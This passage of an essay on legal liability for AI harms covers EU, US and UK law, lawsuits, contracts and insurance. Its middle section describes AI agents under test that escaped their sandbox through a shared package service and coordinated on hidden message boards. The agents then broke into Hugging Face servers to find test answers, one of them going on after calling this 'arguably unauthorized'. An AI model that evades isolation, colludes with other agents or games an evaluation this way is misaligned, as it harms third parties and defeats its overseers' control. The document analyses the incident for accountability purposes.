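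The statute's weak point is insolvency, because it adds no joint and several liability to what existing law allows, so a rejected applicant may lose a bankrupt developer's share of the damages. To help courts determine who did what, developers must give operators documentation of the system's intended uses, training data and known limitations, and both must keep records for three years, according to the summary in Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 he must usually give companies 60 days to fix a violation before acting. Knowing or repeated offenders do not get the 60 days, which reduces the incentive to wait for a notice before complying. Hospitals and regulated medical devices are largely exempt from the documentation and notice duties, but not from the rule that divides fault.

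Contracts between developer and operator cannot move the damages for one party's own discrimination onto the other, but either can buy insurance.

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, would let people sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings or breaking an express promise. It would also make developers strictly liable for systems in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. In a design claim, the victim would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. Unlike the European directive, the bill covers financial and reputational harm.

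Under the bill, operators would be liable as developers only if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. A clinic whose only fault was poor checking would therefore owe nothing under the bill, although state negligence law would still apply. But if the developer is insolvent or out of the court's reach, the operator takes its place and may have to pay whatever the developer would have owed. For the clinic, this would have much the same effect as joint and several liability.

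The bill would also forbid developers from using contract terms that waive an operator's rights, dictate where or how the operator may sue, or unreasonably limit liability. Neither company could put such terms in its conditions for users, and courts would refuse to enforce them. The bill would also cover lawsuits over harm that happened before it became law, but this provision gives developers no incentive to take more care because the conduct that caused the harm is already past.

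### American lawsuits against developers

Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, tested whether a developer can be liable for what its AI does when someone else is using it. She sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at that early stage and allowed product liability claims about the app's design, rather than the ideas in its conversations. The judge also let claims against Google proceed, partly because Google might have supplied a component of the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

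No jury decided whether the app was defective, and other judges are free to disagree with the ruling because no appeals court reviewed it. The ruling still raises the expected cost of a careless design, because a company that cannot get a case dismissed early has to pay for a trial or a settlement. Other developers learn little from a private settlement about what the company should have done differently.

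In Mobley v. Workday, Derek Mobley sued a company whose software screens job applicants. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used the software, and all of them rejected him. Workday argued that employers make the hiring decisions and that it only sells software. In July 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated part of the hiring decision to it. She worried that treating software differently from human decision-makers would severely weaken discrimination laws. In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claims go forward on behalf of rejected applicants aged 40 and over across the country. Neither ruling found that the software discriminated.

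If the agency theory holds, developers and employers will both face liability for the same rejections. That should strengthen a developer's incentive to fix mistakes when one customer's claims are too small to worry it, since a tool that screens applicants for thousands of employers repeats the same mistake at all of them. The developer can fix the mistake once, more cheaply than the employers can. In Benavides v. Tesla, by contrast, a jury has reached a verdict against the developer, assigning it a third of the fault.

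### Companies that blamed their own chatbots

Operators have had little success denying responsibility for what their systems told people. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was in effect a "separate legal entity" and that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the website. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

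The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *AI and Liability* (2026) that accepting such excuses would give companies a reason to replace human staff with AI, since only the AI's mistakes would cost them nothing. This is a good argument, but Moffatt was decided by a small-claims tribunal whose decisions do not bind other courts, and 812 dollars is too little to make an airline test its chatbot. The ruling matters mostly because the airline can expect to lose the many similar claims that could follow.

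In an ongoing dispute in Germany, a regional court in Munich ruled on 28 May 2026 that AI summaries shown above Google's search results were Google's own content (LG München I, 2026). The summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court held Google directly responsible for them and denied it the legal protection that search engines and hosting services enjoy. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains the reasoning. Courts had spared search engines a general duty to monitor because the internet would be unusable without search engines. People can find their way with links alone, so that reason does not cover summaries. The court also rejected Google's argument that users could check the sources, because a summary that reads as a complete answer gives them no sign that they should.

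Google is both developer and operator here, so the ruling doesn't divide liability between the two. It is an interim order for Google to stop repeating the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and it awards no damages. *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules* (Foo, 2026) reports that Google told Reuters the case was about "specific and narrow errors" and that it would appeal. Google then settled before a higher court could rule, according to Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (2026).

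German courts disagree about whether Google is directly liable for its AI summaries. In early June 2026, a Berlin court heard a perfume company's complaint that the summaries showed its brands beside cheap imitations (LG Berlin II, 2026). It treated the summaries as another form of search result, for which Google has only limited, indirect liability, as The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* (2026) explains. In September, a court in Aachen followed the Munich ruling in a case where Google's AI had attributed another man's criminal case to a doctor who had just left his post as a chief physician. The results are easier to reconcile than the reasoning, because the Berlin summaries accurately repeated what other websites contained, whereas the Munich and Aachen summaries made connections that no source had made. Vetrugno notes that a court in Hamm allowed an appeal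 to the Federal Court of Justice in a related case, so the Federal Court may settle the question.

The main difference for incentives is when the duty to take care begins. If Google is liable only after a complaint, it has reason to handle complaints well, but it is not liable for errors that nobody reports. Direct liability gives it a reason to prevent false summaries before anyone sees them. etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026) describes a Hamburg court order from September 2025 that falls between these two rules. The court attributed the summary directly to Google but required it to act only once the victim had shown that the claim was false. The choice of rule made no difference to the doctor in Aachen, because he had sent Google a detailed explanation in August and it had refused to act.

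Schneier estimates that Google produces 16,000 faulty summaries a second, based on a 10% error rate and five trillion searches a year. The true number must be lower, because not every search produces a summary. Still, the chance that any one victim notices and sues is small, and a fine that applies only to repeating the same false claim gives Google little incentive to prevent other false claims.

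### Britain's law on self-driving cars

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility from user to company more clearly than any of these laws. The government may authorise a car to drive itself only if it can do so safely and legally without a person watching it. Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that is answerable for how the car drives itself. This will usually be the carmaker or the software developer.

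The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, prosecutors cannot charge her with offences that arise from the way it drives, such as speeding or running a red light. She still has to be fit to drive, keep the car insured and roadworthy, and make sure children wear seat belts. If the car signals her to take over, she has a set period to do so, after which she is responsible as the driver again. When a car has no user-in-charge, as with a driverless taxi, a licensed operator has to oversee the journey.

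Under the Act, the user has no duty to watch the road while the car is driving itself. This is its main difference from the arrangements under which Vasquez and McGee were held responsible. If a car needs watching, the government cannot authorise it and the driver remains fully responsible. The Act would not have protected McGee, because Autopilot required his attention. In authorised cars, the Act avoids holding users responsible for a machine they have little reason to watch. Companies also commit an offence if they market a car as self-driving without authorisation, which is relevant to the complaint about Autopilot's name.

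The regulator can fine the company, require changes or withdraw the authorisation, and the company commits a crime if it hides safety information or gives false information. Authorised cars must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company that falls short risks losing its whole business in the country, which is a much stronger threat than a single victim's lawsuit.

An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation. If a car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim, who doesn't have to prove a defect or anyone's carelessness. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. It may refuse or limit payment for an owner's own injuries if the owner tampered with the software or failed to install an update that they knew was critical to safety, which gives owners a reason to keep the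 software current. So although the company is responsible for the driving, the insurer, whose premiums the car's owner pays, compensates the victim first, and the developer pays only if the insurer recovers the money from it.

The government aims to bring the full system into effect in the second half of 2027. It planned to allow pilots of driverless taxi and bus-like services from spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme. Until the authorisation scheme starts, the immunity does not cover any private cars.

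### The same error in three legal systems

The British Act covers only vehicles, so a British patient whose tumour was missed relies on ordinary negligence and on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which, like the old European directive, does not mention software. The table below roughly compares her position with that of other patients. It assumes that the system first came onto the market in 2027 and that state and national rules take their most common form.

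| What happened | European Union | United States | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer didn't test, clinic checked | Developer pays, and presumptions help the patient prove it | Developer pays if she proves a defect or carelessness under state law | Developer pays if she proves carelessness, or if a court accepts software as a product |
| Developer tested, clinic didn't check | Clinic pays if she proves its fault | Clinic or physician pays if she proves malpractice | Clinic or health service pays if she proves negligence |
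| Both were careless, developer is bankrupt | Clinic pays, or the importer if the developer is foreign | Clinic pays everything or only its own share, depending on the state | Clinic pays everything |
| Both were careful | Patient bears the loss | Patient bears the loss | Patient bears the loss |

The three legal systems differ least when both parties were careful. None of them compensates a patient for an error that nobody could reasonably have been expected to prevent, unless a court finds the software defective despite the testing. They differ most when the software was untested, because a European patient then has a much easier case to prove. An American patient may have one advantage, since a jury can add punitive damages, as one did against Tesla.

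Suppose a self-driving car makes an error and hits a pedestrian, and neither the pedestrian nor the person inside did anything wrong. In Britain, the insurer will pay once the scheme is running. In the EU, the pedestrian can claim from the manufacturer if the car was defective, and the traffic laws of many member states also make the owner's insurer pay regardless of fault. In most American states, the pedestrian has to prove a defect or somebody's carelessness, and may spend years arguing over each party's percentage of fault, as Benavides's family has.

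The British method could also work for the clinic. The clinic's insurer would pay every patient with a missed tumour and could then sue the developer. With its own experts and hundreds of similar claims, the insurer should win more often than a patient suing alone. If it won 70% of its cases against developers that skipped testing, compared with 40% for patients, the developer would run the test, as it would under the European presumptions. The patient would be paid even when everyone was careful. Whether the clinic would check the scans as well depends on whether its insurer charges more to clinics that don't.

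## Harm by AI agents that no person intended

Most of the cases so far involve a system that did its job badly. An AI agent can also do something that would be a crime if a person did it, even though nobody told it to or wanted it to. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hacking law fits this case badly because it depends heavily on what people intended.

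### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its new models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. In the test, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they found a way to leave each other messages, reached the internet and looked for the answers. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold some, and from 11 July they broke into its servers.

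METR's investigation found that more than 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them carried out the attack (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

None of this improved the agents' scores. Most of them already had the correct answers, but they had read about the test online and concluded that the scoring would also check how they had found those answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

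OpenAI also published parts of the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and then kept looking for the solution. Another waited until a different agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. If an employee had written notes like these, a prosecutor would treat them as strong evidence of intent.

### Who could have prevented it

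The people who set the task ran it without the safeguards that normally stop customers from using the models for hacking. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that this was deliberate, because the test was meant to measure the models' full abilities. Removing the safeguards for such a test is sensible if the agents cannot get out. But 198 of the 898 tasks were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI could have limited the effort agents spent on these tasks, or rewarded agents for reporting that they were stuck. Instead, its training had sometimes given high rewards to agents that cheated.

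The people who isolated the agents blocked direct internet access but let the agents install software through a shared internal service that was connected to the internet. The agents used that service to exchange messages and to reach the internet. Giving each agent its own sealed copy of the software it needed would probably have been slower and more expensive, but it would have prevented both.

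People monitoring the agents saw warning signs well before the attack. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and agents going online when they should not have been able to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Axios reports that responders traced it to agents using the board to move through the network, and that on-call staff decided the test could continue.

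By 4 July the agents' activity had crashed the shared service. The security team removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board, according to OpenAI, even though other staff had known for weeks. Agents had a new board running by 8 July, and two days later they were sharing working passwords for Hugging Face accounts.

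People outside OpenAI contributed too. Users had left those account credentials exposed on the internet, and Hugging Face's software had weaknesses that nobody had found. But Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring did not prompt an investigation until 19 July.

This makes the case a poor example of the gap Matthias described, in which nobody could have foreseen what the machine would do. Nobody at OpenAI predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular, but staff knew that agents were escaping their isolation. The case looks more like the problem of many hands, since each group knew some of the facts and can plead ignorance of the rest. On Jiang and Naumov's account, one would look for whoever should have made sure that a warning seen by researchers in May reached the security team in July.

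The incident is also a rare example of what a developer gives up to take care. After the attack, OpenAI tightened its controls "at the cost of research velocity" while it fixed the weaknesses. A company racing its competitors mainly loses time by taking care, whereas most of the harm from an escaped agent falls on strangers. OpenAI accepted the delay once the attack was public, but it had not accepted even the delay of stopping one test on 27 June, when only its own staff knew.

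### Why hacking law looks for intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main federal hacking law in the United States. One of its central offences is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. Another is knowingly sending harmful code with intent to cause damage. Causing damage recklessly is also an offence, but only if the person accessed the computer intentionally.

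In the Hugging Face case, agents accessed the company's servers, but the people involved intended to run a test. The law doesn't recognise software as capable of having a guilty mind. If no employee meant the agents to enter those servers, it is hard to identify anyone who had the required intention.

Companies can commit crimes because American courts treat what employees know and intend in the course of their work as the company's own knowledge and intent. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, a federal appeals court let a jury add together what different employees knew. This would matter for OpenAI, where one team had seen the message board and another was rebuilding the service. But other courts have resisted combining knowledge this way, and it is more useful for proving knowledge than intent. Adding up everything OpenAI's staff knew on 10 July would show that the company knew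 its agents were getting out, but not that it meant them to attack Hugging Face.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders, could limit the use of hacking laws (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Keith (2026), in *Panel*, describes an October discussion at which speakers warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law. Both points seem right, since an engineer who misjudged an alert did not intend a crime.

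Still, a rule that requires intent or knowledge gives companies a reason to look less closely. Because staff investigated the June alert, OpenAI can no longer say it was unaware, which leaves it in a worse legal position than if nobody had looked.

### What negligence would require

Negligence does not require intent. According to Keith, a victim has to show that the company owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions, that the victim suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the failure caused the injury. The June decision to let the test continue would be the most useful evidence of carelessness. OpenAI itself says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

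The other elements are less certain. OpenAI had no contract with Hugging Face covering its tests, so a court would have to decide what duty a company that trains agents to hack owes to strangers on the internet. A duty seems reasonable, since strangers are the obvious victims if such agents get out. American courts also often hesitate to award negligence damages for purely financial loss, and much of Hugging Face's loss was probably the cost of investigating and repairing its systems.

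Hugging Face does not seem to want to sue. It reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent". Negligence doesn't require malice, but the remark suggests how the company saw the matter. Hugging Face works with AI developers every day, so it has good reasons to stay on friendly terms with the largest ones. When the victim won't sue, the developer's expected damages are zero, however clear its carelessness.

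### Two lawsuits by others

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided "somebody" should sue after Hugging Face indicated that it would take no legal action and Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face.

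LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to access one. The part about causing access helps LASST, because OpenAI's staff need not have entered the system themselves. The complaint also relies on AB 316, California's ban on the defence that an AI system acted autonomously (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, and its best argument is probably that the company kept testing after it had seen agents escape.

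LASST, which does not claim that anyone hacked it, is suing under California's unfair competition law. That law lets private parties sue over a breach of another law if the breach caused them to lose money or property. LASST says it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the incident, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. California's highest court accepted a similar theory from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim has some chance. But OpenAI can argue that LASST lost nothing, because explaining this kind of danger is its normal work.

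LASST wants a court order that keeps OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers and makes the company change what the group calls unsafe development practices. The group would get no damages, so the financial threat to OpenAI is small, but a court order on how the company tests its models could cost it much more. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

Florida's case began before the intrusion and mainly concerns other harms. In June the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had helped people commit violence, including a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. WGCU's *Florida Attorney General Uthmeier says state files suit against OpenAI* (2026) lists the claims as negligence, product liability, public nuisance and unfair trade practices. On 28 September Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary order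 forbidding OpenAI to develop new models without independent safeguards and approval. The motion cites the attack on Hugging Face and Altman's own calls for government action, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI answered that it had already paused training of its most capable models and that governments have an important role in setting safety standards.

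A ban on new models would threaten OpenAI much more than any likely award of damages. The motion's evidence is only weakly linked to its claims, because the intrusion shows that OpenAI failed to contain agents in its own laboratory, while the lawsuit concerns a chatbot that it sells to the public. Neither judge had ruled when these reports appeared, between 28 September and 3 October. Alabama's attorney general has separately subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states have asked it to preserve documents. These steps could eventually give a better-placed plaintiff the evidence for a negligence claim.

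### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill on 1 October to extend the federal hacking law to agents. According to a summary by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the bill sets different standards for operators and developers. An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The federal and state attorneys general could also go to court to stop either one.

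The developer's standard would fit the Hugging Face case well, because OpenAI was running a hacking test and knew what its models could do. The dispute would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. The phrase "had reason to know" also gives developers less to gain from staying ignorant, since they could not avoid the standard just by refusing to test.

The operator's standard is harder to interpret. An agent cannot be reckless in the legal sense, which means being aware of a serious risk and ignoring it. So either the operator must be reckless to be liable, or the operator is liable whenever an agent it chose to run behaves as a reckless person would. Hawley has written that his legislation would make users liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. That wording favours the first, narrower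 reading.

The choice affects how careful an operator will be. Suppose the clinic uses an agent to collect patients' earlier scans from other hospitals. When one hospital's system blocks the agent, the agent breaks in and does $100,000 of harm. The developer can test how the agent behaves when something blocks it, and the clinic can restrict the agent and read its logs. The costs and chances of harm are the same as for the missed tumour. Assume that victims trace every break-in and that courts consider the developer's test a reasonable safeguard.

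| Rule | Developer tests | Clinic checks | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both liable only if they intended the break-in | No | No | $10,000 |
| Developer must have reasonable safeguards, clinic liable only if aware of the danger | Yes | No | $8,500 |
| Developer must have reasonable safeguards, clinic liable for any break-in by its agent | Yes | Yes | $7,000 |

Under the middle rule, a clinic that never reads the logs never becomes aware of the danger, so it saves $2,500 and owes nothing. The broader reading gives the clinic a reason to check the logs, but it also makes the clinic pay for some break-ins it could not have prevented.

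Hawley's argument for the bill is about incentives. He predicted at the Senate hearing that companies facing liability would pay "a little bit more attention" when they develop and train their models. OpenAI made large changes after the attack without such a law, but by then the publicity was already doing it considerable harm. Liability would have mattered more in May and June, when few people knew of the problem and stopping the test looked more expensive than continuing. Murphy stresses that executives could go to prison. That threat works even against a company too poor to pay damages, and executives cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders.

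Several Republican senators at the hearing worried about falling behind China, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. The opposite objection is that the bill asks too little. Ohm wants strict liability for developers, under which courts would not have to decide which safeguards are reasonable for a kind of agent that barely existed a year ago. OpenAI's isolated test environment might well have looked reasonable on paper. Liability for accidents during testing could also discourage testing, although developers could reduce that risk by isolating their agents better.

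The bill has not become law. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent*, which the law firm Dickinson Wright published on 9 November 2026, still discusses what would happen "if it passes".

### Tracing an agent's actions to a person

All of these rules require somebody to find out whose agent did the damage. Hugging Face's records showed what the intruder had done on its servers, but after reconstructing more than 17,000 recorded events the company still did not know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI linked the breach to its model on 20 July, using its own records, and told Hugging Face.

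An AI agent's owner may never be identified if they keep poor records or do not come forward. In May 2026 an attack involving hundreds of software packages forced RubyGems, a public registry for programmers, to pause new signups. Independent researchers later attributed it to OpenAI's agents, partly because some package names contained "oai" and the code looked machine-written. Dickinson Wright reports that OpenAI is investigating. These clues suggest OpenAI's involvement, but a court would want more evidence, and someone else could have used "oai" to implicate OpenAI.

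When harm is hard to trace to its source, developers take less care, for the same reason they do when evidence is weak. Under ordinary negligence, the developer of the clinic's agent would stop testing if victims traced fewer than about 42% of break-ins.

A long chain of agents makes this harder. Suppose the clinic's agent hires a second company's agent to find old scans, and that agent passes the job to a third, which breaks in. The clinic's log shows a harmless request, and the third company's log shows an instruction from another machine. In the Hugging Face case, agents working on separate tasks took over each other's goals, so even a complete record of one agent's task would not have explained what it did. To connect the harm to a human decision, the logs would have to show

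- which organisation was running each agent, and on which version of which model
- who set the original goal, and in what words
- which agent passed which instruction to which other agent
- what each agent was allowed to do at the time, and who had allowed it.

The logs would also have to be stored where the agents cannot reach them. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of its cloud systems and could read credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, told the senators that developers should preserve agents' written reasoning as well. That reasoning would help explain why an agent acted, but it would provide little evidence of what the people behind the agent knew.

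People could not read all these records. According to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026), METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that the speed and volume of agents' work often make detailed human supervision impossible, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. This matters less for liability than for prevention, because an investigator needs to read only the part of the log that concerns the harm.

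CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* describes a draft bill by Senator Mark Warner that would have the Federal Trade Commission keep a registry of companies that sell agent software, partly so that people can find out which human owns an agent. A registry would help with agents that identify themselves, but the agents that entered Hugging Face used other people's accounts, so the trail first led to the account holders. An identifier would be more useful if the operator's network attached it to everything an agent sent out, but agents that escape their network, as these did, could then send things out without it.

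Openly released models are the hardest to trace. Anyone can download one, retrain it and run it on a private computer, so the original developer has no logs of what it does and cannot switch it off. Several people may have modified the model before it caused harm, and Keith's panel named this as a case where liability is hard to establish. OpenAI expects open models to match its own models' abilities soon. Open models also have defensive uses, and Hugging Face relied on its own to reconstruct the attack.

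### Following the choices or finding the owner

In a 2026 article in *PNAS*, Hilbert proposes handling harm that AI agents cause without anyone intending it by tracing human choices through five stages. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, has instead suggested an analogy with animal owners.

An investigator who traces the human choices behind a harm keeps going even if no one had a guilty mind when it occurred. In the Hugging Face case, the investigator would examine the decisions to switch off safeguards, to connect the agents to a shared service and to let the test run after the June alert. This approach places responsibility on the people who could have acted differently and shows each of them what to do better. However, it depends on records, and the parties who might be responsible keep most of them.

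Liability for harm done by an animal mostly doesn't depend on what its owner intended. Under the traditional common-law rule, someone who keeps a tiger is liable for the harm it does, however careful he was. The same is true of a dog's owner only if he knew or had reason to know that this dog was dangerous, for example because it had bitten someone. An AI agent built to hack resembles the tiger. Even if a court treated OpenAI's agents like dogs, the escapes in late May would have given OpenAI reason to know that the agents were dangerous.

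Someone hurt by an animal only has to find out who owns it, which is much easier than reconstructing a series of decisions in a company. But an animal usually has one owner, while an agent may have a developer, an operator and a user. If the law treats one of them as the owner, the others have no reason to take care, as with strict liability on a single party. The two ideas would work better in sequence: the victim would collect from whoever ran the agent, and that party could then recover money from others whose choices had contributed, much as a British insurer can after a self-driving car crashes.

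With an open model, the owner would presumably be the person running the copy, and the original developer would be more like a breeder. Treating people who run such models as owners gives them a reason to supervise the models, but it does little for the victim if the owner is a student with no savings. The speakers on Keith's panel discussed compulsory insurance partly with catastrophic losses in mind.

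## Whether contracts, insurance and legal protections lead to more risk

The legally liable party does not always bear the loss. A developer can pass it to customers by contract, an operator can insure against it, and legislators can limit either one's liability. All of these protections could weaken the incentive to take care. Safety features don't shift losses, but they might have the same effect because people who feel safer sometimes take more risks.

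### The terms on which developers sell

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which businesses accept when they build on its models, provide the models' outputs "as is", with no promise that they are accurate. Customers must decide whether an output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it first, and must warn their own users to check factual claims. Neither side can recover more than the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and neither can recover anything for lost profits or lost data. The cap covers negligence and strict product liability as well as breach of contract.

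In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI made customers "solely responsible" for all use of the outputs. The agreement also capped each side's liability at 12 months' payments, with exceptions that included gross negligence and wilful misconduct. A newer agreement took effect in January 2026, and the cap remains, according to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks such documents. Figures credited to TermScout and Stanford CodeX (2025) put the share of AI vendors that limit their own liability at 88%.

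Both companies promise to defend customers who are sued because an output infringes a copyright or another intellectual property right, and the cap does not apply to that promise. Neither company's terms contain a similar promise for harm caused by a wrong output. OpenAI's 2025 agreement instead required the customer to cover OpenAI's losses if a third party sued over the customer's application. A clinic that built a chatbot for its patients could therefore have had to pay damages that a patient won from OpenAI.

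Terms for AI agents give customers still more responsibility. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make users responsible for what their agents do and for overseeing them, including by reviewing their actions. Porter and colleagues hold that a duty has to be achievable. The duty to review often isn't, because agents can work faster than anyone can read.

### When moving the loss to the customer does harm

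Suppose the clinic pays the patient $100,000 for a missed tumour and its contract lets it recover nothing from the developer. The clinic checks the scans, because checking saves it $4,000. It would also pay the developer to test, and if it can tell a tested system from an untested one, the total cost is $7,000, as low as under the best liability rules. The contract does no harm here because the price gives the developer a reason to test, as liability otherwise would. A large hospital group that tries out systems on its own scanners before buying is close to this case.

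A small clinic that cannot tell the two systems apart will pay the same for both. The developer then saves $2,500 by skipping the test, and the total cost rises to $8,500.

A warranty can solve the small clinic's problem. If the clinic checks, a developer that promises to pay for every missed tumour expects to pay $2,000 if it tests and $6,000 if it doesn't. A developer that tests can offer the warranty for $4,500, while one that doesn't must charge $6,000, so the promise is evidence of testing. But a clinic with a full warranty has no reason to check, so the developer would have to make the warranty conditional on checking. OpenAI already attaches a similar condition to its copyright promise, which lapses if the customer disabled or ignored the relevant safety features. The same idea could work for factual errors, but the developer would need a way to verify that customers checked. One faulty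 update could also trigger claims from thousands of customers at once.

A liability cap set at a year's fees gives the developer very little reason to test. If the clinic pays $12,000 a year for the system, testing saves the developer at most 4% of that, or $480. The clinic would have to pay $62,500 a year for the savings to cover the $2,500 cost of a test. If one test serves six such clinics, the developer saves up to $2,880, slightly more than the test costs.

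Consumers are the least able to protect themselves by choosing carefully. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen found in 2014 that only one or two in every 1,000 people shopping for software online opened the licence agreement. OpenAI forbids consumers to use outputs about a person to make medical, credit, employment and similar decisions about them. This ban keeps the system away from decisions it may be unsuitable for if people obey it, but if most have never seen it, it shifts the loss without preventing it. According to ConductAtlas, consumers who suffer a loss themselves can recover what they paid in the past 12 months or $100.

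Contracts bind only the people who agree to them, so the patient can still sue the developer where the law allows it. The AI LEAD Act would bar terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability to its customers.

### Insurance that ignores checking

Now suppose the clinic bears the whole loss, the developer doesn't test, and the clinic buys insurance. Checking is worth $4,000 to whoever pays for the harm. If the insurer covers everything and charges all clinics the same premium, the insurer gets the whole $4,000, so the clinic stops checking.

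The clinic itself pays for this through its premium. An insurer that expects no checking has to charge at least $10,000, while an uninsured clinic expects to spend $8,500, with $2,500 going to checking and $6,000 to harm. The clinic would rather promise to check and pay a lower premium, but the insurer has no reason to believe the promise because it can't verify the checking.

| Insurance policy | What checking saves the clinic | Does it check? |
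|---|---|---|
| None | $4,000 | Yes |
| Full cover, same premium for every clinic | $0 | No |
| Clinic keeps 20% of the loss, same premium for every clinic | $800 | No |
| Full cover, premium of $10,000 without checking and $6,000 with it | $4,000 | Yes |

The traditional remedy is to leave part of the loss with the customer, but the clinic would have to bear 62.5% of the loss before checking paid for itself, so the policy would hardly protect it. A premium that depends on whether the clinic checks gives it both protection and a reason to be careful.

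Insurers seldom know for certain who is careful. Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, models an insurer whose audit reveals the truth with probability q. When the audit fails, the insurer charges a standard rate. If r is the share of the loss that the customer keeps, and the insurer adds nothing to the premium for its own costs, the share that still depends on the customer's behaviour is

r + (1 − r) × q.

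If insurance covers the whole loss, the clinic checks once the audit succeeds 62.5% of the time. If the clinic keeps 20% of the loss, about 53% is enough. An insurer could plant errors, as Yin and colleagues suggest employers do, and base the premium on how many the physicians catch.

Bauer's paper is mainly about how professionals can prove they can still catch an AI system's mistakes. One way is to promise clients compensation, which costs skilled professionals less because they make fewer costly mistakes. In the model, buying a larger policy from an insurer that doesn't audit doesn't widen the range of jobs for which this promise separates skilled professionals from unskilled ones. Insurance also reduces the reward for preserving the skill, and audits restore part of that reward. These results are theoretical and not based on data, and Bauer works for a compliance firm, a type of business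 that gains when insurers demand audits.

Compulsory insurance, which Weil and others propose for AI, has the same weakness. Under strict liability, the developer with only $50,000 had too little to lose and skipped the test. If the law makes it insure the full $100,000, testing saves it $4,000, but only if the premium depends on testing. The requirement would protect patients either way, but it wouldn't make the developer more careful if the premium were the same with or without the test.

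### What insurers have done about AI

Some insurers have started to exclude AI from their cover. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators to approve policies with AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them yet.

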